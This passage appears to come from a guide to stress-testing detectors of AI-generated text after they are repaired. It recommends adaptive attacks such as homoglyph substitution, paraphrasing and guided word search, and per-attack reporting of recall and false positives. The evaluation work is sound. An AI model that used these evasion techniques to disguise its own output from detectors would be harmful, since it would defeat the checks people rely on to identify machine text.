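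3. Run the original attack again from the unedited machine texts. Replaying the texts that fooled the old detector shows only whether the new one recognizes them. Let the attack use the repaired detector's log-odds, and allow more queries than before, since some repairs only slow the search down.

4. Let the attacker respond to the repair. If the detector cleans its input, try look-alikes that its table omits. If a guard searches for substituted words, add its output to the attack's constraints.

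5. Run at least one attack of a kind that the developer didn't use for the repair. A detector retrained on synonyms should face paraphrases, and one retrained on paraphrases should face a guided word search. Choose this attack before seeing any results. If the developer later trains on it, the next retest needs a new one.

6. Report the results for each attack separately, with recall before and after, the false-positive rate and the number of queries. An average over many weak attacks can hide one that still succeeds half the time.
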